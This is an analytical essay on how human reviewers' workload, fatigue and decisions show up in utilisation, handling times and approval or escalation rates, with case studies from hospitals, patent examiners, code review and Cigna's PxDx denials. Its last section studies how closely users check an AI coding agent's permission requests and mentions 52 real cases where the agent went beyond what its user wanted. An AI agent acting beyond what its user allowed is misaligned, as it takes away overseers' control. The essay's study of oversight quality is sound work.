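Lee and colleagues did measure errors. They recruited 28 students with no experience of air traffic control, gave them five minutes' practice and had each complete three trials of up to 20 minutes. In each trial, aircraft crossed a screen in straight lines. When a new one appeared in magenta, the student had one chance to slow it down, speed it up or leave its speed unchanged. At least one choice always avoided a collision. Choosing a wrong speed or deciding too late counted as an error.

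A new aircraft appeared as soon as the student had dealt with the last one, so the student was idle only during set breaks. Lee and colleagues arranged work and breaks in four patterns, mixed in different orders.

| Break | Work that followed | Share of decisions that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 75 seconds | 33% |
| 15 seconds | 135 seconds | 34% |
| 22.5 seconds | 195 seconds | 35% |
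| 30 seconds | 240 seconds | 34% |

Every pattern gave the students about a tenth of their time off, whether in many short breaks or fewer long ones, and the four error rates did not differ significantly.

Within each pattern, errors rose as the work went on. Lee and colleagues restarted the utilisation figure at every break. After a 30-second break and 15 seconds of work, a student had worked for 15 of the last 45 seconds, so utilisation was 33%. By the end of that pattern it had climbed to about 90%. The line that fitted the results best was

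probability of an error = 0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

The students therefore made errors on about 30% of decisions at 50% utilisation, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. The line has no threshold at 70% or any other level of utilisation.

However, fitting a straight line is a weak test for a threshold, because the line has the same slope throughout. Given the lengths of the four patterns, more than three quarters of the work also took place above 70%, which left relatively little data from below that level. The rise was small, and it may be less certain than the reported significance level indicates, because the calculation treated nearly 2,700 short stretches of work as independent when they came from only 28 people.

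"Utilisation" also had an unusual meaning here. The students worked just as continuously at 33% as at 90%, and the only difference at 90% was that more time had passed since their last break. Lee and colleagues did not compare a slow stream of aircraft with a fast one, which is the comparison a bank would want, so their result may be better evidence about breaks than about busyness. Errors became more common over a few minutes of unbroken work and less common after a short rest, which could be mild fatigue that sets in and fades very quickly.

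Lee and colleagues found no sign that the effect accumulated. Errors were no more common late in a trial than early, and students' performance did not depend on the previous pattern. They conclude that designers of such systems can focus on what happens between one break and the next. But no trial lasted longer than 20 minutes, and students could rest for up to five minutes between trials. Every pattern also ended at about 90%, so the experiment had no lighter workload for comparison.

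### From twenty minutes to a working day

These results may well not apply to a bank's fraud team. A late decision about an aircraft can cause a collision, whereas a held payment waits until an analyst opens it. Some of the extra errors at high utilisation may have been late decisions, which would appear in a payment queue as longer waits rather than wrong answers.

The meaning of 70% utilisation also depends on whether monitoring counts as work. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, repeats the 70% claim but excludes monitoring from utilisation in her own drone experiment, counting only time spent on particular tasks such as identifying a target or answering a message. By that measure, an operator at 70% may spend the other 30% watching a map for trouble, whereas a fraud analyst at 70% has 18 minutes in the hour with no case to review.

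Both differences suggest that reviewers could work above 70% without losing accuracy, but the length of the working day suggests the opposite. Twenty minutes is too short to show what happens in the sixth hour, and the full decline in Mackworth's clock watchers took longer than that to appear. An analyst at 65% all day might do worse by late afternoon than a student at 90% for a quarter of an hour. The analyst is also trained for her work, while the students had only five minutes' practice and got about a third of their decisions wrong even just after a break.

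The 70% rule is therefore poor evidence about how accurately people review cases. A bank can still set a utilisation limit to control delay. For a team of ten with six-minute cases, even an 85% limit would keep the average wait to about two minutes. To learn whether accuracy falls at high utilisation, the bank would have to compare how many known errors the same analysts catch in busy and quiet hours, at similar times of day.

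### Too little to do

Low utilisation could also cause problems. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators can lose track of a situation through boredom as well as overwork. Psychologists often draw the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with the best performance at moderate workloads. This is known as the Yerkes–Dodson law, after research from 1908.

Some kinds of oversight would leave people with almost nothing to do. *Beyond safety drivers*, a paper on remote drivers who could take over from driverless cars, uses Californian data from 2018 in which the best performer needed human help once every 11,000 miles, roughly a year's driving for a private car. A remote driver responsible for only one such car would intervene about once a year, and the paper treats such staffing as extreme.

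Hart ran an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to see what people do when they have very little work. Volunteers spent four hours in a mock control room in groups of three, and each person supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets. The vehicles moved slowly, only four targets appeared during the session, and the software prompted them for a decision about the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The room had snacks, magazines and internet access, and people could use their phones. Hart obtained complete data from 30 people.

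The required tasks took up only 1.9% of the volunteers' time, but they were busy for 11.4% of it because they made extra work for themselves, such as additional searches. Those who received the most prompts were no busier overall than those who received the fewest. Video recordings showed that the volunteers gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the session, watched it while doing something else for 22%, and ignored it for 44%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

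Hart compared the people who had little to do with people in an earlier study who had been busy for 30% to 70% of the time. The scores of those with little to do ranged from above the busier group's best to below its worst. More than a third of them destroyed every hostile target, and five destroyed none. The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in length and in the number of targets. Hart also could not properly test the lower end of the Yerkes–Dodson curve, because her three groups ended up equally busy.

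How people divided their attention may have mattered more than the total amount they gave. The top scorer watched the screen with full attention for 75% of the session. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another volunteer but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour and scored almost as well. Across the whole group, more attention was associated with better performance, though the relationship was only marginally significant.

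A fraud analyst with a quiet queue has an easier task than Hart's volunteers because her next alert stays in the queue until she gets to it. But when someone supervises an AI agent that rarely asks for permission, low utilisation is a reason to check whether they are still watching.

High utilisation does not prevent monotony when errors are rare. An analyst who spends 90% of her time on six-minute cases handles nine an hour. If one automated decision in twenty is wrong, she sees an error about every two and a quarter hours, and if one in a hundred is wrong, she can work a whole shift without seeing one. She is busy all day but spends nearly all of that time confirming correct decisions.

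### Exposure to fatigue

Utilisation is most useful as an early warning of overload. A calculated figure above 100% means the team cannot review every case properly at its current pace, and a figure that stays near 95% means a small increase in alerts will produce a long queue. Combined with a record of breaks, utilisation also shows who has worked long stretches without a pause.

A daily average of utilisation can hide long stretches of unbroken work. Suppose two analysts each have seven available hours and an average utilisation of 80%. One is busy for 48 minutes of every hour. The other works four hours without a gap and is then busy for 53% of the remaining three. If unbroken work causes fatigue, the second analyst is far more exposed to that risk, but the bank will see this only if it calculates utilisation by the hour.

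Even an hourly utilisation figure measures exposure to a possible cause of fatigue, not fatigue itself. Of two analysts at 85%, one may have slept for eight hours and the other for three. People can also tire at low utilisation. Hart cites a study of Predator drone crews who flew long missions with little to do, and who showed fatigue and boredom even on four-hour shifts.

Time spent on a task is also an uncertain guide to how demanding it feels. In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson used records from ten pilots who rerouted simulated delivery drones to predict whether each pilot would rate the work as more or less demanding than the median. Their best models were right 64% to 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These models relied on how quickly pilots responded, how many changes they made and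 how many drones needed rerouting, but none included the total time a pilot spent on a reroute. With only ten pilots, this is weak evidence, but it gives employers little reason to treat busy time as a substitute for asking people how hard the work was.

Fatigue can raise or lower utilisation. Suppose a team is at 80% utilisation with six-minute cases. If tired analysts slow down and take 6.6 minutes per case, utilisation rises to 88%. If they skim and take 5.4 minutes, it falls to 72%, and a manager who looked only at utilisation would think the pressure had eased. Both changes come entirely from handling time, which the bank can examine case by case.

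## Case handling time

Handling time is the time from opening a case to deciding it. Cycle time is handling time plus waiting time, which the case spends in the queue. A customer with a held payment notices only the cycle time. *Business Process Simulation* (2024) defines all three for event logs, the timestamped records that software keeps of who did what, but it calls handling time "processing time".

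### What the log records

An analyst opens an alert at 10:00 and reads it for 2 minutes. She spends 5 minutes looking up the recipient in another system, takes a 10-minute break with the alert still open, then reads for 3 more minutes and releases the payment at 10:20. The log shows a handling time of 20 minutes, but she worked for 10. Software that counts only her activity in the alert window would record 5.

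Many systems try to exclude idle time by ignoring periods without clicks or typing, so the measured time depends heavily on the cut-off. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research on how clinicians use patient records, found 58 articles that measured active use, but only 34 of them explained or cited a definition of it. Epic, a health records software company, counts users as inactive after five seconds without activity. If an analyst studied a payment history for forty seconds without touching the mouse, such a rule could leave most of that time uncounted.

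Some logs record only when a case ended. *Repairing Activity Start Times to Improve Business Process Simulation* (2022) estimates the missing start by assuming that a worker who finishes one task immediately begins the next. That assumption is reasonable for an analyst with a full queue, but it would add her lunch break to the first alert of the afternoon. Cases can also overlap, typically because a worker starts a second case while waiting for information missing from the first (*Discovering Business Process Simulation Models in the Presence of Multitasking*, 2020). Two alerts open for the same ten minutes then add up to twenty minutes of handling time, and the log rarely shows how the analyst divided her attention.

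Software that takes part in the review causes a different error. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where bots produced about 38% of the code review records. A bot often responds within seconds, so counting its response as the start of the review would have recorded hours of waiting for a person as reviewing time.

### Averages and very short reviews

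The mean is the usual summary of handling time, but one case left open by mistake can distort it. In an invented example, an analyst decides twenty alerts in the morning and twenty in the afternoon.

| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts decided in 10 seconds | 0 | 8 |
| Alerts decided in 4 minutes | 20 | 11 |
| Alerts left open for 35 minutes | 0 | 1 |
| Mean handling time | 4.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
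| Median handling time | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Share decided in under 15 seconds | 0% | 40% |

The afternoon mean matches the morning's only because the alert left open offsets the eight hurried decisions. Without that alert, the mean would be 2.4 minutes. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is a better guide to the analyst's ordinary pace because one very long case hardly affects it. But it would not fall until about half of the alerts were hurried, so the bank also needs to know the share of very short reviews.

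A review counts as very short if it took less time than a person needs to read the information the decision depends on. A bank could set this limit for each kind of alert by timing a few careful analysts. Ten seconds might be enough to recognise a customer's regular rent payment but far too little to investigate a new account, so a single limit for all alerts would either flag sensible decisions or miss hurried ones.

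### Faster or slower, for better or worse

If an analyst's median handling time falls from six minutes to four over three months, she may have learned to spot the relevant details sooner, or the bank may be sending her easier alerts. She may also be tired and skimming, or she may have decided to work faster because customers are waiting. A rise from four minutes to six is just as ambiguous, because tired people reread, but reviewers also slow down when they take more care or get harder cases.

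He et al. encountered this problem with pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author, after allowing for size and month. They also attracted about 9% more comments from people, but no more rounds of revision. The researchers infer that reviewers were more engaged, but acknowledge that the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways that their size did not capture. Other research suggests that AI-written code needs more back-and-forth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

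### The effect of case mix

Handling time can change even when no reviewer does anything differently. Take a queue of 100 cases, of which 70 are easy and need two minutes each, and 30 are hard and need eight. The mean is

(70 × 2 + 30 × 8) ÷ 100 = 3.8 minutes

The bank then improves its system, which starts clearing half of the easy cases by itself. Reviewers now receive 35 easy cases and the same 30 hard ones, and the mean becomes

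(35 × 2 + 30 × 8) ÷ 65 = 4.8 minutes

Handling time per case has risen by a quarter, but the reviewers' total work has fallen from 380 minutes to 310. A manager could easily mistake the longer handling time for fatigue.

A change in case mix can also conceal a change in behaviour. If the reviewers responded to the new queue by spending six minutes on each hard case instead of eight, the mean would be (70 + 180) ÷ 65, or 3.8 minutes again. The bank would see no change in the mean, even though its reviewers were spending a quarter less time on the cases that need the most time.

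The median does not solve this problem. It stays at two minutes when the system clears 35 easy cases, but it would jump to eight if the system cleared six more easy cases, because hard cases would then outnumber easy ones. The simplest precaution is to report easy and hard cases separately. Statistical adjustment can account for finer differences between cases.

### Speeding up, then slowing down

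People may work faster when a queue grows and slower once they have kept up the faster pace for a while. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found both effects at an American hospital. They analysed about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients and the stays of 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients.

When the porters' load rose by 20%, they finished a trip about 3% faster, but they slowed down after four hours of heavier load than usual for the shift. In the version of the model that includes both effects, a 20% rise in load shortens a trip by about 2.2%, and four hours at that level lengthens it by about 1.4%. A porter could therefore be hurrying and tired, yet finish an average 13-minute trip only about six seconds faster than normal.

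In the surgery unit, stays were about 20% shorter when load was 10% higher. A week at 1% above the usual load lengthened the stays of newly admitted patients by about 2%, or six hours. Patients who arrived after a period of overwork were also more likely to die in hospital. The average risk was 6.8%, and the estimate was about 2.2 percentage points higher if the unit had been running ten percentage points above its usual occupancy, though the margin of error was very wide. Current load had no significant effect on deaths in hospital, but higher load led to earlier discharges, which Kc and Terwiesch link to an increase of fewer than one death per thousand cases after discharge.

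Porters' work is more like reviewers' work than surgical care is, because one porter does each job from start to finish, while the length of a surgical patient's stay depends on many people and on how quickly the patient heals. But the hospital kept no record of porters' mistakes, so the evidence about individual pace comes from porters and the evidence about quality comes from surgical care.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, another hospital study, found an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. As hospitals filled up, stays first lengthened, then shortened, then lengthened again when staff could no longer compensate by working harder. If reviewers behave similarly, a bank cannot assume that a busier queue always moves handling time in the same direction.

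### Less time for each patent

The best evidence here that limited time makes review less effective comes from patent examiners. An examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting an application must grant it, much as an analyst who finds nothing wrong approves the system's proposal. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through their careers using data on 1.4 million American applications.

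Each promotion to a higher pay grade reduces the time a patent examiner is supposed to spend on an application by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14. Over that range of grades, with years of experience held constant, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents.

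Easier applications probably do not explain the result, since supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. Differences between strict and lenient examiners do not explain it either, because Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with herself. Promotion also brings more independence, which could make an examiner more lenient, but only the last two steps change how closely colleagues check her work.

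It is less certain that the additional patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. In support, they found that when examiners were given less time, owners renewed the resulting patents less often and later patents cited them less often. Both are indirect signs of quality. The study also measured the hours examiners were allowed, which may differ from the hours worked. Even so, it suggests that a reviewer under time pressure will drop the slowest checks first and approve more, without necessarily being tired. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to alerts that take minutes to review.

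### When a shorter check is the right one

Cutting a check short can be reasonable, because every other case in the queue has to wait for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) derives mathematically how a decision-maker should balance accuracy against delay. In the model, she runs imperfect tests on each case to determine which of two types it is. She updates her belief after each test and continues only while that belief lies within a certain interval.

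With an empty queue, for example, an analyst might keep investigating while she puts the chance of fraud between 5% and 95%. With thirty alerts waiting, she might stop once it reaches 20% or 80%. These figures are invented, but Alizamir and colleagues show that the interval should shrink as the queue grows and, at least under certain conditions, as she completes more tests. If her estimates are accurate, a decision made at 20% or 80% has a one in five chance of being wrong, compared with one in twenty at 5% or 95%, and she accepts the extra errors so that other customers wait less.

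Less intuitively, the analyst in the model should stop sooner on each case when cases are harder to call from the outset, and in a congested queue she should sometimes decide against the test results. From the log, her employer would struggle to distinguish these decisions from poor work. The balance also depends on the cost of a delay and of a mistake, so a queue of small card payments could justify much shorter checks than a queue of possible network intrusions.

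People do not follow the model closely. In a laboratory test of the theory, *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* found that they stopped too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Their accuracy was lower and their delays more costly than necessary. A bank that looks for hurried reviews only at its busiest times could therefore miss those that happen when the queue is short.

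### Code review after output doubled

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers' workload rose suddenly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests per engineer. They reached it in the tenth month. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

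The number of changes that the median reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled, while the number she commented on stayed at about three a month. Across the company, the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. These figures cannot be used to determine how many approvals were hasty, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

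Company-wide speed figures were misleading. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of completed changes were finished, counted from the first saved piece of code. Across the company, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received written comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through the slower, more thorough kind of review, which is the reverse of the case-mix example.

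He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that only undid an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse and would miss many defects, and the company's engineers had become used to AI tools over many months. The results could mean that reviewers had been spending time on changes that did not need it, or that problems had yet to surface.

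### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

Some handling times are too short for any real check. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. An algorithm checked whether each test or procedure was on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

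At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her more than 2,000 hours at even a minute each. Former employees said that doctors approved the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one described doing fifty in ten seconds. The average is therefore not really a handling time, since nobody handled the claims individually. It is too short for doctors to have read the medical records, however skilled they were or easy the claims.

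Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. Cigna also said these reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It declined to explain further. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna health plans later sued in California, alleging that the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

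The 1.2 seconds are strong evidence that the doctors added no medical judgement, but they do not show how many denials were wrong. ProPublica describes one patient whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would reveal only a small share of any errors. The times also do not suggest fatigue, since rested doctors using the same procedure would presumably have been just as quick. A former executive who helped create the system said it was designed to skip individual review, because reviewing each denial would have been an "administrative hassle" and required many more doctors.

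A long handling time is much weaker evidence of a careful review than a short one is of a cursory review. An analyst who leaves an alert open for six minutes may have spent that time on her phone.

### Handling-time targets

Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. Many employers use a milder version, such as an expected number of cases per hour. Such measures give staff a reason to change their handling times, and some ways of doing so make the review worse.

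A bank might set a target average of four minutes for the queue described above, in which easy cases take two minutes and hard ones eight. An analyst whose alerts are 80% easy averages 3.2 minutes and meets the target. A colleague with equal numbers of easy and hard alerts averages five. To reach four, she would have to cut her time on each hard alert from eight minutes to six, even if she was already the better reviewer. She could also avoid hard alerts, or escalate them early so that the remaining work counts towards someone else's time. If the clock starts only when she opens an alert, she could do her research before opening it.

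A target for average handling time makes the measure less useful for detecting fatigue. A tired analyst may slow down enough for her manager to notice, but a four-minute target gives her a reason to skim just enough to keep her average on target. If she does, her handling times look the same at the end of the shift as at the beginning. A minimum time has a similar weakness, because she can decide to approve an alert after ten seconds and leave the window open until the minimum has passed.

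He and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their company counted completed changes, which did not measure how much human review had declined. They advise organisations to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. This would at least make the trade-off visible, but staff can meet a target for depth without doing the work. For example, an analyst who must comment on every alert can type "checked" each time.

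## Approval, override and escalation rates

Handling time shows how long an analyst spent on an alert, but not what she decided. The bank's log also gives her approval, override and escalation rates, which add up to 100%. On the bank's example day, the rates were 90%, 7% and 3%. If tired analysts decide differently from rested ones, these rates might show it.

### Why fatigue can move escalation either way

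Suppose an analyst opens a hard alert late in her shift. A proper investigation would take six minutes. Escalating would take two, because she has to write a note for her senior colleague, and approving would take one second. If she is too tired to investigate, she can save effort by either escalating or approving. She will probably escalate if she worries about making a mistake, since someone else then has to decide, or approve if she mainly wants to clear her queue.

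These two reactions can cancel out across a team. If one tired analyst starts escalating 5% of her cases instead of 3%, and a colleague with the same number of cases drops from 3% to 1%, their combined rate stays at 3%.

Researchers who study service businesses call this kind of choice gatekeeping. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) model a gatekeeper who diagnoses a customer's problem and either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems. Shumsky and Pinker use the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist to derive the best referral rate for the firm.

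A simplified version for the bank, with invented costs, shows how this works. Investigating an alert costs £3 of the analyst's time, a senior colleague costs £12 and never errs, and a wrong decision costs £150. If *p* is the analyst's chance of deciding correctly, keeping the alert costs

£3 + (1 − *p*) × £150

on average. This is less than £12 only if *p* is above 94%. An analyst who would be right 96% of the time should therefore keep the alert. If fatigue lowers her accuracy to 90%, keeping it costs £18 and she should escalate. A tired analyst who escalates more may be doing exactly what the bank would want, provided she notices that her judgement has got worse.

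The reviewer can also approve the alert without reading it. If the system is wrong on one hard alert in five, approving a hard alert unread costs the bank £30 on average, but the reviewer loses almost nothing.

Shumsky and Pinker also consider a firm that can't observe how able its gatekeepers are or how complex each problem is. In that case, bonuses based only on referral rates don't always produce the best result, and the firm may also have to reward the number of customers served. A bank that tells its analysts to escalate no more than 3% of cases faces a similar difficulty, because an analyst with unusually hard alerts can comply by approving some that she should have escalated. A single target is also unlikely to suit both experts and less experienced analysts, because the less experienced should probably escalate more.

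### Busy midwives

*Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) uses records of 16,355 births over five years at a large British teaching hospital to study how gatekeepers act under pressure. The gatekeeper is the midwife, who looks after each mother and delivers the baby if all goes well. If not, she refers the mother to a doctor, who uses instruments or performs an emergency caesarean.

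The researchers measured workload as the number of other patients per midwife during the three hours before each birth. They classed a case as complex if the hospital had induced labour with drugs. The table gives their estimates for a very quiet unit (two standard deviations below the average workload) and a very busy one (two above).

| | 0.39 patients per midwife | 1.90 patients per midwife |
|---|---|---|
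| Complex cases that a doctor delivered | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| Other cases that a doctor delivered | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Other cases in which the mother had an epidural | 32.0% | 22.8% |

Busy midwives referred more of the complex cases and fewer of the others. These changes cancelled out, so workload had no detectable effect on the overall referral rate. A hospital that tracked only that rate would have missed both changes.

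Referrals to doctors fell in the simpler cases because busy midwives arranged fewer epidurals. An epidural, an optional injection that relieves labour pain, requires a midwife to stay with the mother for at least half an hour afterwards. It also makes the mother about 19 percentage points more likely to need a doctor to deliver the baby. Once the researchers accounted for epidurals, workload had no remaining effect on referrals in the simpler cases.

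A busy fraud analyst might similarly stop phoning customers about doubtful payments. She would then escalate fewer payments, because she would no longer hear the odd answers that used to worry her. But any fraud would still be there, whereas a patient who doesn't have an epidural has one less reason to need a doctor.

Freeman and colleagues couldn't assign workloads at random, but mothers arrived irregularly enough that busy periods were largely due to chance. Poorer care in busy periods might have led to some of the referrals by causing complications that required a doctor. The researchers found no decline in the babies' health scores, which counts against this explanation, but severe tears during delivery became more common. The table compares extremes of workload, whereas an increase of one standard deviation raised referrals of complex cases by only about 1.4 percentage points. The study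 recorded how busy the unit was but not how tired each midwife was. A midwife at the start of her shift might have responded to a busy unit in the same way.

### When senior colleagues are busy too

Doctors in a crowded emergency department also admit more patients to the hospital. *Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2017) uses data from 373,663 visits to a British hospital to study two errors: admitting a patient who could have gone home, and sending home one who should have stayed. When crowding rose by one standard deviation, avoidable admissions rose by 7.7% and wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, though the evidence for the fall is weak. At the average rates in the data, this means about 33 more avoidable admissions and three or four fewer wrongful discharges per 10,000 visits.

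The researchers attribute this to doctors fearing a wrongful discharge more than an avoidable admission. One doctor told them that "No-one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to a hospital." With less time for each patient, the doctors were less sure of their diagnoses and admitted patients when in doubt. The researchers measured both error rates indirectly. They inferred the change in avoidable admissions from patients who left hospital within a day without any recorded treatment, and counted a discharge as wrongful if the patient returned and was admitted within a week. Even so, the pattern suggests that whether pressure raises or lowers escalation depends on which mistake people get blamed for. A bank that punishes missed fraud will probably see more escalation on a busy day than one that punishes delay.

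The extra referrals reach the specialists when alert volume is already high, so their workload grows faster than the number of alerts. Suppose the bank receives 100 alerts an hour, analysts escalate 3% of them, and two specialists share the escalated cases, which take 15 minutes each. The specialists have 45 minutes of work for every 120 minutes available, a utilisation of 38%. If alerts rise by half to 150 an hour and the busier analysts escalate 6%, the specialists' work triples to nine cases an hour, which take 135 minutes and bring utilisation to 113%.

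Overloaded specialists may then turn cases away. In the maternity unit, a doctor was about ten percentage points less likely to deliver a baby if another patient was using an operating theatre at the time. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes cite two studies in which full intensive care units blocked admissions and discharged patients early. At the bank, seniors might send cases back or take hours to answer, and analysts would soon learn not to escalate. The escalation rate could therefore rise in the morning because analysts are busy and fall in the afternoon because seniors are overloaded, even though nobody is less tired. The bank could more easily tell why the rate had changed if it recorded how long escalated cases wait and how many the seniors return.

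Losing this route can lead to more wrong decisions. The hospital had a separate unit where senior emergency doctors could observe uncertain cases for up to 24 hours. According to *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, a later version of the study, only 9.9% of patients went through the unit, but without it unnecessary admissions would have been 14.3% higher and wrongful discharges 29.6% higher.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

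An override rate combines overrides of wrong decisions with overrides of correct ones:

override rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides. On the bank's example day, 5% of the reviewed decisions were wrong, and the analysts overrode 64% of those and 4% of the correct ones. The formula gives an override rate of 0.05 × 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 7%, which matches the log.

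Very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Suppose the system decides 100 of 10,000 cases wrongly.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 15% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 2.8% |
| Wrong decisions overridden | 90 | 15 |
| Correct decisions overridden | 198 | 277 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Both reviewers approve 97.1% of cases, but one lets through 10 wrong decisions and the other 85. When errors are this rare, most overrides are false alarms, so a small change in false alarms can hide a large drop in the number of errors caught.

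Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose the bank's override rate falls from 7% to 5.2%. Exactly the same fall would occur if the system improved so that only 2% of its reviewed decisions were wrong and the analysts were as good as before, or if the system was unchanged and the analysts caught 28% of its errors instead of 64%.

The approval rate limits how many errors the reviewers can have caught. Suppose a bank knew from later complaints that at least 10% of the decisions in a queue were wrong. If its analysts overrode 2% and escalated 1%, they must have approved at least seven in ten of the wrong decisions. The high approval rate is evidence of poor review here only because the bank knew the minimum error rate from another source.

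### Ability and reluctance to object

The careless reviewer might be unable to recognise errors, or she might recognise them and be reluctant to object. Signal detection theory, which supplied the measure of sensitivity *d′* earlier, also has a measure for the criterion:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false alarm rate and *z* is the same conversion as before. A *c* of zero means the reviewer favors neither approving nor objecting, and a higher *c* means she is more reluctant to object.

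For the careful reviewer, *z*(*H*) is 1.28 and *z*(*F*) is −2.05, so *d′* is 3.33 and *c* is 0.39. For the careless reviewer, *z*(*H*) is −1.04 and *z*(*F*) is −1.91, so *d′* is 0.87 and *c* is 1.47. The careless reviewer is much worse at telling wrong decisions from right ones (lower *d′*) and more reluctant to object (higher *c*).

Telling her to be more critical would therefore do little good. To catch 90% of the errors with a *d′* of 0.87, she would also have to reject about 66% of the correct decisions. She needs better information, more time, more training or perhaps a rest. If her *d′* had been 3.33 with a high *c*, encouraging her to object might have been enough.

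The calculation assumes that the evidence in right and wrong cases follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of real cases. In practice, calculating *H* and *F* also requires cases whose right answers are known, and a log of approvals doesn't record the right answers.

### Approving 97% of an agent's requests

The AI company Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Until August 2026, when Anthropic began making automated checks the default, the agent's standard setting was to ask permission before running a command or changing a file, but not before reading or searching files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and infers that many approve by reflex without reviewing each command. That inference depends on several further assumptions.

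Users' 3% refusal rate suggests poor review only if a careful user would refuse clearly more. That depends on how many requests deserve refusal, which Anthropic doesn't report, though it acknowledges that most are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, and actual users would seem to refuse too many. If one in five were harmful, users could be catching at most 15% of the harmful requests.

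The little evidence available suggests that harmful requests are uncommon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test using 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, which were all the company found. Anthropic explains that the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture it. But the cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful command that nobody noticed.

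The low refusal rate would also have to reflect how users treat permission requests in particular. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't accept everything it puts in front of them. But a user can reject a sensible plan because she prefers another approach or has changed her mind, and plans come up when changing course is easy. The careful reviewer in the table above, with her 90% detection and 2% false alarms, would produce both of Anthropic's rejection rates if about 42% of plans and 1.1% of commands deserved rejection, and I don't find those proportions absurd.

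Finally, the unread approvals would have to come from habit, but users may instead have decided that reading the requests isn't worth the time. Their settings partly support this second explanation. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off altogether, and turning them off is a choice, though perhaps a poor one.

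These settings also affect which requests are counted. Users who trust the agent most see few requests or none, so the 97% comes disproportionately from people who have kept the requests on. That makes their low refusal rate slightly more surprising. But a broad rule removes risky commands from the count along with safe ones.

The earlier Anthropic article gives an approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate has fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have become less likely to propose something bad, and the identity above can't be used to separate these explanations.

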